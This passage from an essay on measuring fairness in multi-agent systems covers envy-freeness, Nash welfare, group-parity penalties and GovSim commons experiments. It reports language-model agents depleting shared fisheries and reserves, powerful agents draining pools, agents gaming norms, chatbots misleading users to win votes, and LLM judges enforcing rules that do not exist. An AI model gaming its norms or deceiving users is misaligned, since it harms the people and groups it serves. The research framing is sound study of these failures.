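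The same reasoning works for larger groups. Thomson reports a theorem that at any Pareto-optimal division, at least one agent envies nobody. If everyone envied somebody, a path from each agent to one it envies would eventually form a loop. Giving each agent in the loop the share it envies would make them all better off. So if every agent envies another, the division is wasteful, as long as shares can change hands without altering anything else. But a lack of envy does not show that a division is efficient. In the collapse, each of the five agents holds 8 identical apples and nobody envies anybody.

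*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) cites several experiments in which equal returns predicted what people saw as fair, often better than the absence of envy did. Language models seem to give envy more weight. When *Fair Like Us?* (2026) showed models complete divisions, the models consistently preferred envy-free divisions to ones that only gave everyone a proportional share.

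### Items that cannot be split

If two agents want one indivisible item, whoever goes without it will envy the other. The economist Eric Budish proposed a weaker standard, envy-freeness up to one good, or EF1. An agent may envy another, but the envy must disappear if some single item $g$ is taken out of the other's share:

$$v_i(A_i) \ge v_i(A_j \setminus \{g\}) \quad \text{for some } g \in A_j$$

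A stricter version, EFX, requires the envy to disappear whichever item is removed. *EFX Need Not Exist* (2026) gives examples in which no division meets this standard, but they rely on values that are not additive. For additive values, mathematicians have proof that such a division exists, but so far only for special cases, such as groups of three agents. *Complete 0.6477-EFX Allocations in Strongly Polynomial Time* (2026) shows how to find, for any number of agents, a division in which each agent values its own share at no less than about 65 per cent of any other share with any one item removed.

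EF1 is easier to reach. In *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019) proved that when values are additive, every division that maximises Nash welfare (the product of the agents' returns) satisfies EF1.

An argument for this starts from an agent $i$ that envies agent $j$. Among the items in $j$'s share that $i$ values, choose the one with the lowest ratio $v_j(g)/v_i(g)$, which costs $j$ least for each point that $i$ would gain. Since the product is already as high as possible, giving this item to $i$ cannot raise it:

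$$\left(v_j(A_j) - v_j(g)\right)\left(v_i(A_i) + v_i(g)\right) \le v_j(A_j)\,v_i(A_i)$$

The lowest ratio is also no higher than the ratio for the whole share, $v_j(A_j)/v_i(A_j)$. Combining the two inequalities gives $v_i(A_j) - v_i(g) \le v_i(A_i)$, so the envy disappears once $g$ is removed.

An example shows how much the choice of formula matters. Ten identical batteries are each worth 9 points to agent A and 1 point to agent B:

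| Formula maximised | Batteries for A and B | Returns | Gini | Largest envy | Envy after removing one battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 and 0 | 90 and 0 | 0.5 | B, by 10 | 9 |
| Minimum | 1 and 9 | 9 and 9 | 0 | A, by 72 | 63 |
| Product | 5 and 5 | 45 and 5 | 0.4 | None | None |

The division with perfectly equal returns has by far the most envy, and the envy-free division has a high Gini coefficient. The choice between them depends, as with Mandal and Gan's axioms, on whether a point of return means the same for both agents.

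Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026), in *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare*, consider continuous formulas that increase whenever an agent gains, as long as all returns are positive. They prove that among these, only Nash welfare, or a formula that always picks the same divisions, guarantees EF1. No other formula in this class meets the standard even if it is relaxed so that an observer may remove two items, or a hundred. The result holds even if all the items are identical, and also for proportional shares relaxed in the same way.

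The guarantee requires that at least one division give every agent a positive return, because otherwise every product is 0 and the formula needs a rule for breaking ties. It also requires additive values. Without them, maximising the product no longer guarantees EF1, according to *Compatibility of Fairness and Nash Welfare under Subadditive Valuations* (2024). Patches of trees in the commons game probably aren't additive in value, since apples regrow faster near other apples and two adjoining patches can be worth more together than apart. The theorem also assumes that someone hands out the items, whereas agents in the commons game take what they can reach.

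### What an observer has to know

Every training run records the agents' returns, but measuring envy also requires knowing what an agent would have gained from shares it never held. This may be why researchers rarely measure envy in multi-agent learning. *FairTest* (2026), which searches for unfair behaviour in such systems, lists envy-free division among the definitions of fairness but uses the Jain index.

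Envy is easiest to measure when the agents' values are written down. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes envy-freeness as one test of negotiations between language-model agents. Each agent's prompt contains its private values, so an experimenter can use them to calculate what every share is worth to that agent.

An observer can sometimes calculate the values from what agents need. *Trading Utility for Dynamic Fairness in Multiple Resource Division with Sequential Demand* (2026) trains an allocator that divides several resources among users who arrive one after another. A user's utility depends on whichever resource is scarcest relative to that user's demand:

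$$u_i = \min_r \frac{A_{i,r}}{d_{i,r}}$$

Here $d_{i,r}$ is the amount of resource $r$ that user $i$ demands, and $A_{i,r}$ is the amount it gets. Suppose a user needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory per job. With 6 processors and 8 gigabytes, it can run two jobs. If a neighbour has 8 processors and 16 gigabytes, the same formula gives four jobs with the neighbour's share, so the user's envy is 2. During training, the allocator incurs one penalty for envy and another when a user would have done better under an equal split. But only the allocator learns, and the users' demands are given.

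If nobody knows the values, a learner has to discover them. In *Learning Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items from Limited Feedback* (2026), an algorithm proposes a complete division in each round and learns from the agents' responses. *Improved Regret Bounds for Online Fair Division with Bandit Learning* (2025) measures how much total welfare a learner loses over $T$ rounds because it does not know the values at the start. The loss grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ if the learner must guarantee proportional shares, but as $T^{2/3}$ if it must prevent envy. For a million rounds, these come to 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants and slower-growing factors.

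Apples in the four harvests are worth the same to everyone, so envy over shares is the gap in returns. Each excluded agent envies the excluder by 45. When skill is unequal, the slowest harvester envies the quickest by 20, so envy gives the same false alarm as the Gini coefficient.

Foley's original wording, in which agents change places, separates innocent inequality from exclusion, which the formulas based on returns could not do. The slowest harvester would still gather about 10 apples in the quickest one's place, so it has nothing to envy. An excluded agent in the excluder's place would hold the territory and might gather 60, so it has reason to envy the excluder. But the test works only if the observer treats speed as part of the agent and control of the territory as part of the place. If the excluder keeps the others away because it has better aim, a clumsy agent in its place would soon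 lose the territory, and the test would find no envy although the violation remained.

The place test also needs an estimate of an agent's expected return in another's role. In a simulation, an experimenter can swap two agents' starting positions and powers and rerun the episode. Outside a simulation, the observer would need a model of the environment and of how the other agents would respond. Thomson lists several possible swaps for cases where agents affect one another. An observer could exchange two agents' shares or give one agent a copy of the other's share, and the two swaps may give different results.

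Even if an observer could measure envy perfectly, it would be difficult to decide how much should trigger an alarm. Thomson notes that when agents produce goods and differ in productivity, there may be no division that is both envy-free and Pareto-optimal. In such a group, only a wasteful division would avoid triggering an alarm set to respond to any envy. Envy can also arise without anyone misbehaving. *Envious Explore and Exploit* (2025) studies a learning algorithm that serves a series of agents, some of whom envy others only because of the order in which they arrived.

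### Gaps between groups

Another way to compare claims is to group agents by a characteristic that should not affect what they get. *Using Protected Attributes to Consider Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a city where people drive some cars and AI drives the others. The AI-driven cars find better routes and coordinate with one another. If the city decides that people should not lose out, being driven by a human becomes a protected attribute, like age or disability in British equality law.

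La Malfa and colleagues adapted three tests for discrimination by classifiers, which are programs that sort people into categories. In the formulas below, $J_i$ is agent $i$'s expected return, and $\bar{J}_1$ and $\bar{J}_0$ are the average expected returns of agents with and without the attribute.

Demographic parity requires the two averages to be equal, so the gap is

$$\Delta_{\text{DP}} = \left|\bar{J}_1 - \bar{J}_0\right|$$

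Conditional statistical parity requires equal averages only among agents that share some legitimate characteristic, such as patients with equally urgent conditions. If $v$ stands for each level of urgency,

$$\Delta_{\text{CSP}} = \sum_v \left|\bar{J}_{1,v} - \bar{J}_{0,v}\right|$$

This matters when the groups differ for an acceptable reason. If disabled patients in a hospital happened to have less urgent conditions, they might wait longer on average even if the staff treated equally urgent patients alike.

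Counterfactual fairness compares the actual system with one in which every agent's attribute is reversed. If $J_i'$ is an agent's expected return in the altered system,

$$\Delta_{\text{CF}} = \sum_i \left|J_i - J_i'\right|$$

It is the closest of the three to Foley's test because it compares the same agent in different circumstances. But it reverses the attribute for everyone at once, so an agent's return may change because its rivals have become faster or slower.

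The gap between two groups can change while the Gini coefficient stays the same. Suppose two of the five agents in the unequal-skill harvest have a fault that makes them move slowly. If those two collect 10 and 15 apples, they average 12.5, the others average 25, and the gap is 12.5. If they collect 15 and 25, both groups average 20 and the gap is 0. The five returns are the same in both cases, so the Gini coefficient is 0.20 in both.

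If the group has a norm against disadvantaging slow agents as a class, a wide gap may itself be a violation. Without such a norm, the gap shows only who is behind. In the traffic example nobody drives badly, and La Malfa and colleagues suggest changing the roads as a remedy, for instance by reserving lanes for human drivers.

### Training agents to close the gap

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is a widely used learning algorithm that limits how far a policy can change in one update. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, developed a version called Fair-PPO, which penalises agents for gaps between groups. For demographic parity, the penalty is

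$$L_{\text{fair}} = \alpha\left|\bar{R}_1 - \bar{R}_0\right| + \beta\left|\bar{V}_1 - \bar{V}_0\right|$$

$\bar{R}_1$ and $\bar{R}_0$ are the groups' average returns in the last episode, and $\bar{V}_1$ and $\bar{V}_0$ are the group averages of the agents' own estimates of their future rewards. The weight $\alpha$ sets the penalty on past gaps, and $\beta$ sets the penalty on expected ones. La Malfa and colleagues added the second penalty because past rewards can be a poor guide in unpredictable environments and early in training. They tried 25 combinations of weights from 0 to 1. With both weights at 0, the method is ordinary PPO.

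One of their test environments was Allelopathic Harvest, a game in which some agents prefer red berries and others blue. Bushes of each colour spread faster when there are more of them, so each side plants and ripens its own colour and obstructs the other. Half the agents on each side can move only every second turn, and this slowness is the protected attribute.

Several combinations of weights produced smaller gaps than PPO, though reward generally fell as the gaps shrank. Agents with the smallest gaps spent much of their time ripening bushes, the action that most helps others, while those with the largest gaps ate more. Inequality across the whole population, measured by the Gini coefficient, did not get worse.

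Some of the narrowing in the gap between fast and slow agents may come from everyone having less. In an earlier version of the paper, La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported that both groups gave up similar proportions of their rewards. If, for example, fast agents fall from 100 points to 90 and slow agents from 80 to 72, the gap narrows from 20 to 18, but slow agents still get 80 per cent as much as fast ones. The Gini coefficient does not change, because it depends only on relative rewards.

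FEN, an older method for training fair agents, shows more clearly the danger of measuring only the gap between groups. Its gap between fast and slow agents was the smallest in the game, so by that measure it had the best outcome. But it also had the most unequal returns overall and very low average rewards, and its agents learned to eat berries until few were left.

The other environment, HospitalSim, is a simulated hospital that receives 300 patients a day. One agent sends patients to wards, another assigns nurses and robots to escort those who have trouble moving, and a third moves doctors to busy wards. The penalty depends on the gap between patients with and without impaired mobility, so the agents learn to be fair to others rather than to one another. The table compares Fair-PPO with PPO, FEN and SOTO, the method of Zimmer and colleagues:

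| Method | Patients treated per day | Gap in patients' rewards | Patients sent to the best ward | Minutes waiting for an escort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 105.9 | 6.83 | 6.0% | 3.94 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.5 | 105.8 | 6.62 | 6.0% | 3.94 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.25 | 105.7 | 6.98 | 6.0% | 4.01 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 | 68.7 | 5.31 | 3.8% | 4.07 |
| FEN | 223.2 | 11.76 | 19.7% | 4.54 |
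| SOTO | 240.0 | 9.10 | 27.6% | 4.51 |

The fairest policy cut the gap by 22 per cent compared with PPO but treated 35 per cent fewer patients, and the wait for an escort was slightly longer. One of the milder policies reduced the gap by 3 per cent with almost no loss in performance, and another made it a little wider. SOTO had a wider gap than any of the Fair-PPO policies but treated more than three times as many patients as the fairest of them, so an impaired patient might well prefer a hospital that used SOTO.

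It is uncertain how much the penalty reduces efficiency. In La Malfa and colleagues' separate comparison of conditional statistical parity, which grouped patients by priority, ordinary PPO treated only 63.9 patients a day. That is fewer than the fairest policy in the table, so the drop from 106 to 69 may come more from differences between training runs than from the penalty. With α at 1 and β at 0, Fair-PPO treated 64.2 patients a day. It narrowed the gap among low-priority patients from 8.10 to 7.44 and among high-priority patients from 5.32 to 5.19, but widened the gap among medium-priority patients from 5.30 to 5.39.

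## The case for judging conduct instead of outcomes

A norm is a rule about what agents do, so an observer could look for violations by checking agents' actions directly. Totals, inequality indices, minimums and envy are instead calculated from what agents received, or would have received in another agent's place. Defenders of checking actions argue that no formula applied to returns can replace it, because the same returns can occur with or without a violation.

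### Fair and foul routes to the same returns

The philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known version of this argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He defended historical principles, which judge a distribution by how it came about rather than by its present shape. In his view, people are entitled to what they fairly acquired from unowned resources and to what they received through a voluntary transfer from someone entitled to it. He gives the example of a thief whose victims could have given him the same goods as presents. Gifts would have produced the same distribution as the theft, but the fact that they were possible does not entitle the thief to keep the goods.

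Another example starts from whatever distribution the reader considers fair, such as equal shares. A million people then each willingly pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with 250,000 dollars, so the shares are now very unequal. Nozick concluded that free choices will upset any fixed pattern of shares, and that maintaining one requires constant interference in people's lives. A departure from the pattern therefore does not prove to an observer that anyone did wrong.

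In the four harvests, unequal skill resembles the Chamberlain case, with unequal returns and no violation. The collapse is the reverse.

The argument applies to every possible formula. Let $h$ and $h'$ be two histories of the same game, let $R$ give the agents' returns after each, and let $V$ be 1 if somebody broke a norm and 0 if nobody did. It can happen that

$$R(h) = R(h'), \qquad V(h) = 0, \qquad V(h') = 1$$

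Returns of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 could come from five agents of unequal skill, or from five equally skilled agents, some of whom kept driving others from the trees. A formula that uses only the returns gives both histories the same score, so an alarm based on it must be wrong about one of them.

Adding up returns over several episodes can make violations look good. If the five agents take turns as the excluder, they all finish with equal returns and more apples than under constant restraint, yet one of them drives the others away in every episode. A utilitarian might say that the group should drop its ban on exclusion. That may be right, but it doesn't change whether an agent broke the ban.

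Outcomes still matter in Nozick's theory. People may claim unowned things only if this leaves others no worse off than if the things had stayed open to everyone. Whether the excluder meets this condition depends on what would have happened otherwise, since the other agents are better off than in the collapse but worse off than if everyone had shown restraint. Returns can also still serve as evidence. If a distribution usually arises by unjust means, finding it is a good reason to investigate.

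### Turning a norm into a test

The most exact way to check conduct is to write the norm as a test on states and actions. If $v_N(s, a)$ is 1 when action $a$ breaks norm $N$ in state $s$, and 0 otherwise, an agent's violations over an episode are

$$V^i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_N(s_t, a^i_t)$$

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes learning systems of this kind, in which the environment labels each state and a separate program uses the labels to determine whether the agent has committed a violation. One of the paper's norms, F(stop | on_road), forbids stopping on the road. The program also weighs reasons for setting a norm aside in a particular context and reasons for restoring it. For example, a designer might allow a car to stop on the road when a pedestrian steps out.

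For the four harvests, a designer could forbid picking the last apple in a patch or driving another agent away, then count each agent's violations. No agent would have any violations under restraint or unequal skill. All five would have some in the collapse, and one would under exclusion. No measure of returns separates the four cases this way, and the counts also show who broke the norm.

Agents can write such tests themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), language-model agents shared a fishery and proposed laws as short Python programs. Each proposal ran on a copy of the fishery before the agents voted, and enacted laws ran in every later round. Catch limits were the most common proposal, at 47 per cent of the total, and the agents passed about a third of them.

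### Over-usage in GovSim

Counting catches above a limit is a simpler conduct measure. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses it in GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents share a resource for up to twelve months. In the fishery version, the agents privately choose their catches each month, then learn what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity of 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses and fishing ends.

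The sustainable catch $f(t)$ is the largest amount that the group can take in month $t$ without leaving fewer fish the next month. Because the fish double, it is half the current stock, or 50 tons when the lake is full. Survival time, $m$, is the number of months before the collapse. Efficiency compares the group's total catch with the 600 tons it would get by taking 50 tons every month:

$$u = 1 - \frac{\max\left(0,\ T f(0) - \sum_i R^i\right)}{T f(0)}, \qquad T = 12$$

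Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' total catches, as in the commons game. Over-usage is the share of individual catches above the sustainable limit, where $r^i_t$ is agent $i$'s catch in month $t$:

$$o = \frac{1}{N m}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[r^i_t > f(t)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. As written, the formula compares one agent's catch with the limit for the whole group, so five agents could each take 20 tons and empty the lake with an over-usage of zero. Piatti and colleagues report high over-usage for runs that ended this way, so they must have applied a lower limit. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, explicitly divides the limit by the number of agents, which would give 10 tons each for a full lake.

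The table shows averages over five runs of the fishery for four models, all of them now old:

| Model | Months survived | Efficiency | Equality | Over-usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 1 | 17% | 100% | 60% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1 | 17% | 97% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 59% | 98% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 91% | 98% | 0.5% |

The Llama agents destroyed the stock in the first month of every run and had the most equal catches in the table. Efficiency does distinguish the collapses from the runs that lasted, as the total did in the four harvests. But the GPT-4o agents reached only 59 per cent efficiency because they fished cautiously, so an alarm set at 60 per cent would go off for them even though they almost never exceeded the limit.

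A still clearer comparison comes from Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, who repeated the fishery experiment and added new models. Five GPT-4o-mini agents took 20 tons each and emptied the lake in the first month. The experimenters then told the agents how large a catch would shrink the stock if everyone took it. With this one extra sentence, the same model fished sustainably for all twelve months. Equality was 100 per cent in both cases, while over-usage fell from 100 per cent to zero. (Curvo and colleagues' over-usage figures for collapsed runs are generally higher than the original ones, so the two sets are not directly comparable.)

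Equality is more informative when only one agent over-harvests. Piatti and colleagues gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle on a sustainable routine, then added a newcomer instructed to care only about profit. Across the fishery and two similar scenarios, equality fell from 94 to 72 per cent, while over-usage rose only from 11 to 16 per cent. Some of the drop in equality may reflect the newcomer's shorter time in the group, but a supervisor would still have noticed it more easily than the rise in over-usage.

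### What newer models do

In 2024, the best model in GovSim sustained the resource in 53 per cent of runs across the three scenarios. Some later models do better, but the results depend heavily on the set-up. Borah tested groups of four agents that shared a pool of money that doubled after each round. When the agents were equals, GPT-5, o3 and several others kept the pool going for twelve rounds in every run, while o4-mini did so in 40 per cent of its runs. GPT-4o-mini also succeeded every time, although it had failed in Curvo and colleagues' fishery. One difference is that Borah's agents also earned a share of whatever they left in the pool.

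Borah then gave one agent more power. A "boss" chose after seeing what the others had taken, and a "king" could also take everything that remained. With a king, GPT-5's pool lasted less than four rounds on average, and only GPT-4o, of the six models in Borah's main comparison, still survived every run.

On average across eleven models, introducing a boss lowered the equality of payoffs by just 4 per cent but roughly quadrupled over-usage. Borah also reports over-usage separately for the powerful agent and the others, which shows who exceeded an equal share. However, the game's rules let the king take the whole remainder. A king's large withdrawal is a violation only if the group has a norm of equal shares, and the over-usage figure can't show whether it has one.

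Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each agent needed seven units of fish per round and starved if it could not cover a shortfall from its savings. The table gives the results for groups that could talk but not make laws. The overshoot score reflects fishing beyond the sustainable level.

| Fish supply | Runs that lasted with nobody starving | Gini (out of 100) | Overshoot |
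|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 52.5% | 7.9 | 20.8 |
| Just enough for five | 5.0% | 10.2 | 59.8 |
| Too little for five | 0% | 8.2 | 54.4 |

The Gini coefficient hardly changed between abundance and fatal scarcity, while overshoot more than doubled. This supports measuring conduct, but scarcity also complicates the idea of a violation, because a count of excess catches does not distinguish greed from need. In the scarcest condition, the lake could eventually sustain a catch of only 28 units per round, but five agents needed 35. Agents that kept to the sustainable limit would have gone hungry unless they had savings or the group had fewer members.

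Most of these models were small or already dated when the studies appeared, so the results do not show how the strongest current models would behave. A model's restraint can also vary with what it is told about the other agents. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told GovSim agents how they regarded one another. Groups with only friendly relations generally fished more sustainably than groups with only hostile ones.

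### A model that reads the record

No simple count can detect a breach of a ban on deceptive advertising. For norms like this, an observer can give a language model the written rules and a record of what an agent did, and ask whether the agent complied. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this approach in three simulated environments:

| Environment | What agents compete for | Source of the written norms |
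|---|---|---|
| Social media marketing | Users' votes for their posts | Meta's advertising policies |
| Chatbot services | Users' preference for one of two answers | OpenAI's usage policies and terms of use |
| Fishery | Fish from a shared lake | A United Nations code of conduct for responsible fisheries |

Rule violations are especially hard to detect from outcomes in the chatbot environment. Agents compete in pairs, and the one with more votes gets 1 point, so sixteen agents earn a total of 8 points per round whether or not any of them break the rules. An honest agent that wins with a better answer also gets the same point as one that wins by cheating.

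Ye and Steinhardt expected half the agents in each population to misbehave because of their training or instructions. GPT-5-mini judged each agent's last three rounds of actions, giving a score of 0 for no violation, 0.5 for uncertain or 1 for a clear violation. Only a score of 1 counted as a violation.

To test this judge, Ye and Steinhardt compared it with a more expensive one built on GPT-5.4. The two agreed on 81 to 89 per cent of agents, depending on the environment. When they disagreed, the cheaper judge more often missed a violation than reported a false one. This is encouraging, but two language models can agree and both be wrong. Even if the more expensive judge were always right, the cheaper one would misclassify 11 to 19 per cent of agents.

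Ye and Steinhardt also studied what to do with the evidence. Agents could report one another, and an agent removed from the environment earned nothing more. Peer reports can be false, so removing everyone who is the subject of a report punishes innocent agents. One remedy is to have a small language model check each report. A better one is to track how reliable each agent has been as a reporter:

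$$\rho_i = \frac{2 + v_i}{3 + v_i + k\,(1 + 2 + \dots + f_i)}$$

Here $v_i$ is the number of agent $i$'s reports that the checker confirmed and $f_i$ is the number it rejected. Each further rejection carries a larger penalty than the last, and $k$ scales these penalties. Every agent starts with a reliability of 2/3. If $k$ is 3, four confirmed reports and no rejections raise it to 0.86, while two confirmed and two rejected reports lower it to 0.29. The checker examines a suspect once the reliabilities of the agents reporting it add up to at least 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough, but agents at 0.29 can trigger a check only if three of them report the same suspect.

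The best method halved wrongful removals compared with removing every reported agent, at the same rate of correct removals. The next table gives scores for the populations in which training had produced the misbehaving agents. Random removal would score 1, and higher scores are better.

| Method | Social media | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
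| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Track reliability, same penalty each time | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Track reliability, rising penalty | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The method with rising penalties came first or second in eleven of twelve combinations of environment and type of misbehaving agent. It works because an honest agent that makes occasional mistakes looks different over time from one that is often wrong. But the GPT-5-mini judge's rulings also determined which removals counted as wrongful, and since it tends to miss violations, some of those removals may have been justified. A single clear violation was enough to count an agent as a violator for the whole run, so the scores do not distinguish agents that broke a rule once from those that did so repeatedly.

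### Incomplete rules and fallible judges

Defenders of outcome measures reply that a conduct measure is only as good as the rule behind it. Alcaraz uses the term "norm avoidance" for cases in which an agent games its norms and so learns something other than what the designer intended. An agent can easily game the ban on picking the last apple in a patch by stripping every patch down to one apple. In the commons game, an empty spot with only one apple nearby regrows at a tenth of the rate in a dense patch. The count of violations would stay at zero while the harvest dwindled, but a designer could detect the problem from the total harvest.

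The designer could then require agents to leave five apples instead of one. But to choose that number, someone has to know how different limits affect the harvest.

A limit can also be too strict. If one GovSim agent catches 12 tons from a full lake and the other four catch 8 each, the group takes 44 tons, below the sustainable total of 50. The agent with 12 tons still exceeds its equal share of 10, so a count of excess catches would include it as one violation, the same as if it had taken 40.

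A group may properly adopt a rule that its members would reject if they understood it. Rehm tested a law that removes an agent from the community, varying only when it took effect. Voters approved the law 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the agent who would be removed immediately, and 55 per cent of the time when the removal waited for a later crisis. An agent that complies with such a law has no violations on its record, even if the law harms others.

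In *CompliBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models that judge whether dialogue systems follow their guidelines, GPT-5 was too strict with compliant replies and too lenient with violations. It sometimes enforced rules that didn't exist, such as demanding exact wording where the guideline allowed a paraphrase. Its most common mistake was applying the wrong guideline, which accounted for 57 per cent of its errors on compliant replies and 70 per cent of its errors on violations. Judging conduct therefore produces false alarms and missed violations, as outcome measures do, but for different reasons.

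Checking conduct also takes more resources than checking outcomes, because an observer needs a record of everyone's actions and a way to read it. Ye and Steinhardt used a very small model to check reports because a large one would be too expensive at scale. When actions are hidden, an agent may have to infer cheating from its own rewards.

### Harm without a violation

Agents can also follow every rule and still cause harm collectively. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, had four copies of the same language model share an energy reserve for 24 rounds. They told each agent to keep its own electricity running for as long as possible. They warned that heavy use could reduce future supply for everyone, but set no limit and did not ask the agents to preserve the reserve.

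Each agent needed 10 kilowatt-hours at night and had a surplus of 7.25 during the day, which left 2.75 to draw from the reserve. The reserve refilled fastest when it was half full. The experimenters kept demand constant and varied how much the reserve could regain in a round:

| Condition | Total need per round | Most the reserve can regain | Equal share of that amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 11.0 | 13.75 | 3.44 |
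| Exact balance | 11.0 | 11.0 | 2.75 |
| Scarcity | 11.0 | 10.0 | 2.50 |
| Greater scarcity | 11.0 | 9.17 | 2.29 |

GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve under abundance and depleted it in both scarcity conditions. Under greater scarcity, the average reserve fell between rounds 5 and 7 below half its capacity, the level at which it refills fastest. The agents then had to buy more electricity from the grid, and the reserve lost some of its capacity. A calculation with the same rules showed that the agents could have avoided this, for instance by cutting flexible demand. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe the result as a failure of the whole system that nobody could detect by examining responses one at a time.

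Someone who favours conduct measures can answer that the group lacked a rule, and that a limit of 2.29 kilowatt-hours per agent would have turned the excess requests into countable violations. But the right limit depends on how fast the reserve refills. A request for 2.75 kilowatt-hours is harmless under abundance but destructive under scarcity if all four agents make it. A record of the requests alone therefore does not show whether they will sustain the resource or ruin it, just as returns alone do not show whether the agents behaved fairly.

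## What rewards stand for and whose welfare is counted

An observer needs a list of returns to compute a total, a minimum or a Gini coefficient. Making that list requires deciding whether a point of reward is worth the same to every agent, which agents to include, and over what period to add up rewards. Two observers who decide differently can disagree even when they apply the same formula to the same run.

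### Comparing one agent's points with another's

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) and later work, Amartya Sen examined what an observer must be able to compare between people to use a given welfare function. The sum requires comparable units, meaning the observer must know that a gain of 1 is as large for one agent as for another, but not which agent is better off. Maximin requires comparable levels, since the observer must know who is worst off but not by how much. The Gini coefficient requires comparable units and levels, and a zero that means the same for everyone. Nash welfare requires a meaningful zero for each agent but no common unit, because it depends only on the ratio between an agent's returns in different outcomes.

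Suppose two agents can end up with returns of (6, 2), the uneven outcome, or (3, 3), the even one. The table shows which outcome each measure ranks higher, and how the ranking responds when somebody changes one agent's scale:

| Measure | Original returns | Second agent's returns × 10 | First agent's returns + 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Uneven (8 to 6) | Even (33 to 26) | Uneven (18 to 16) |
| Minimum | Even (3 to 2) | Uneven (6 to 3) | Even (3 to 2) |
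| Product | Uneven (12 to 9) | Uneven (120 to 90) | Even (39 to 32) |
| Gini (lower is better) | Even (0 to 0.25) | Uneven (0.27 to 0.41) | Even (0.31 to 0.39) |

Multiplying the second agent's returns by ten reverses every ranking except the product's. Adding 10 to the first agent's returns reverses only the product's. (Adding 10 to the second agent's returns instead would reverse the rankings by minimum and by Gini coefficient.)

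The scale for comparing agents' rewards has to come from outside their behaviour, because an agent's best policy stays the same if its designer multiplies all its rewards by ten or adds a constant to its reward at every step of a fixed-length episode. In the commons game, the designers set this scale by giving every agent the same reward for an apple, so returns are comparable at least as counts of apples. When separate firms build the agents, nobody has set a common scale for the whole group.

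An observer could try to create a common scale by dividing each agent's return by the highest return it could get, then adding the results. If (6, 2) and (3, 3) are the only possible outcomes, the uneven one scores 1 + 0.67 = 1.67 and the even one 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so the uneven one ranks higher whatever units the agents started with. But if a third outcome, (12, 0), becomes possible, the first agent's best return rises to 12, and the scores become 1.17 for the uneven outcome and 1.25 for the even one. The ranking reverses although neither outcome has changed. The method also compares welfare between agents, because it assumes that the best attainable outcome is equally good for each of them.

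The envy test does not require comparing rewards between agents, because each agent values all the shares on its own scale. Conduct measures do not require it either, because they count acts. A utilitarian adds up rewards across agents, and so has to defend how one agent's rewards are weighed against another's as a moral judgement.

### Rewards and welfare

Even comparable rewards may not measure anyone's welfare. Designers choose rewards to make agents behave in a certain way, and can include bonuses and penalties solely for that purpose. In Woodgate and colleagues' study, for example, foragers earned a reward for giving a berry to a neighbour even though this left them with less food, so it made sense to measure their well-being separately.

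The difference can be large. With the inequity-averse rewards of Hughes and colleagues, the excluder in the four harvests would score 57.75 and each excluded agent −41.25. Those scores add up to about −107, while the apples add up to 120. Under restraint both totals are 100. Adding up the training rewards would therefore rank exclusion far below restraint, while adding up the apples would rank it first. The formula doesn't show whether the penalties describe how badly the agents fare, which would make the reward total the right one, or are only a training device, which would make the apple total better.

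Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the agent that acts from the "beneficiaries" its actions affect. Each beneficiary has its own reward function, and the welfare function applies to the beneficiaries' returns. La Malfa and colleagues' simulated hospital has this structure, with the patients as beneficiaries.

An agent's score can be a poor substitute for its user's interests. If one of Ye and Steinhardt's chatbots won a vote by misleading the user, its return rose while the user's welfare fell, and every measure computed from the agents' returns would count the deception as a gain for that agent.

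Rawls would have an observer compare people's "primary goods", such as income and liberties, which are more concrete than satisfaction and useful to people whatever else they want. Counting apples fits this approach well, but less well when agents' needs differ, as when one forager must eat twice as much as another to survive.

### Sellers and buyers

The choice of whom to include can reverse a verdict even when everyone agrees on the unit. Suppose two sellers earn 2 each, and their buyers gain 10 in total from low prices. The sellers then collude by coordinating to keep prices above the competitive level, which raises their earnings to 4 each and reduces the buyers' total gain to 4. Total welfare rises from 4 to 8 if only the sellers are counted, but falls from 14 to 12 if the buyers are included.

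| Who is counted | Total | Minimum | Product | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two sellers | 4 → 8 | 2 → 4 | 4 → 16 | 0 → 0 |
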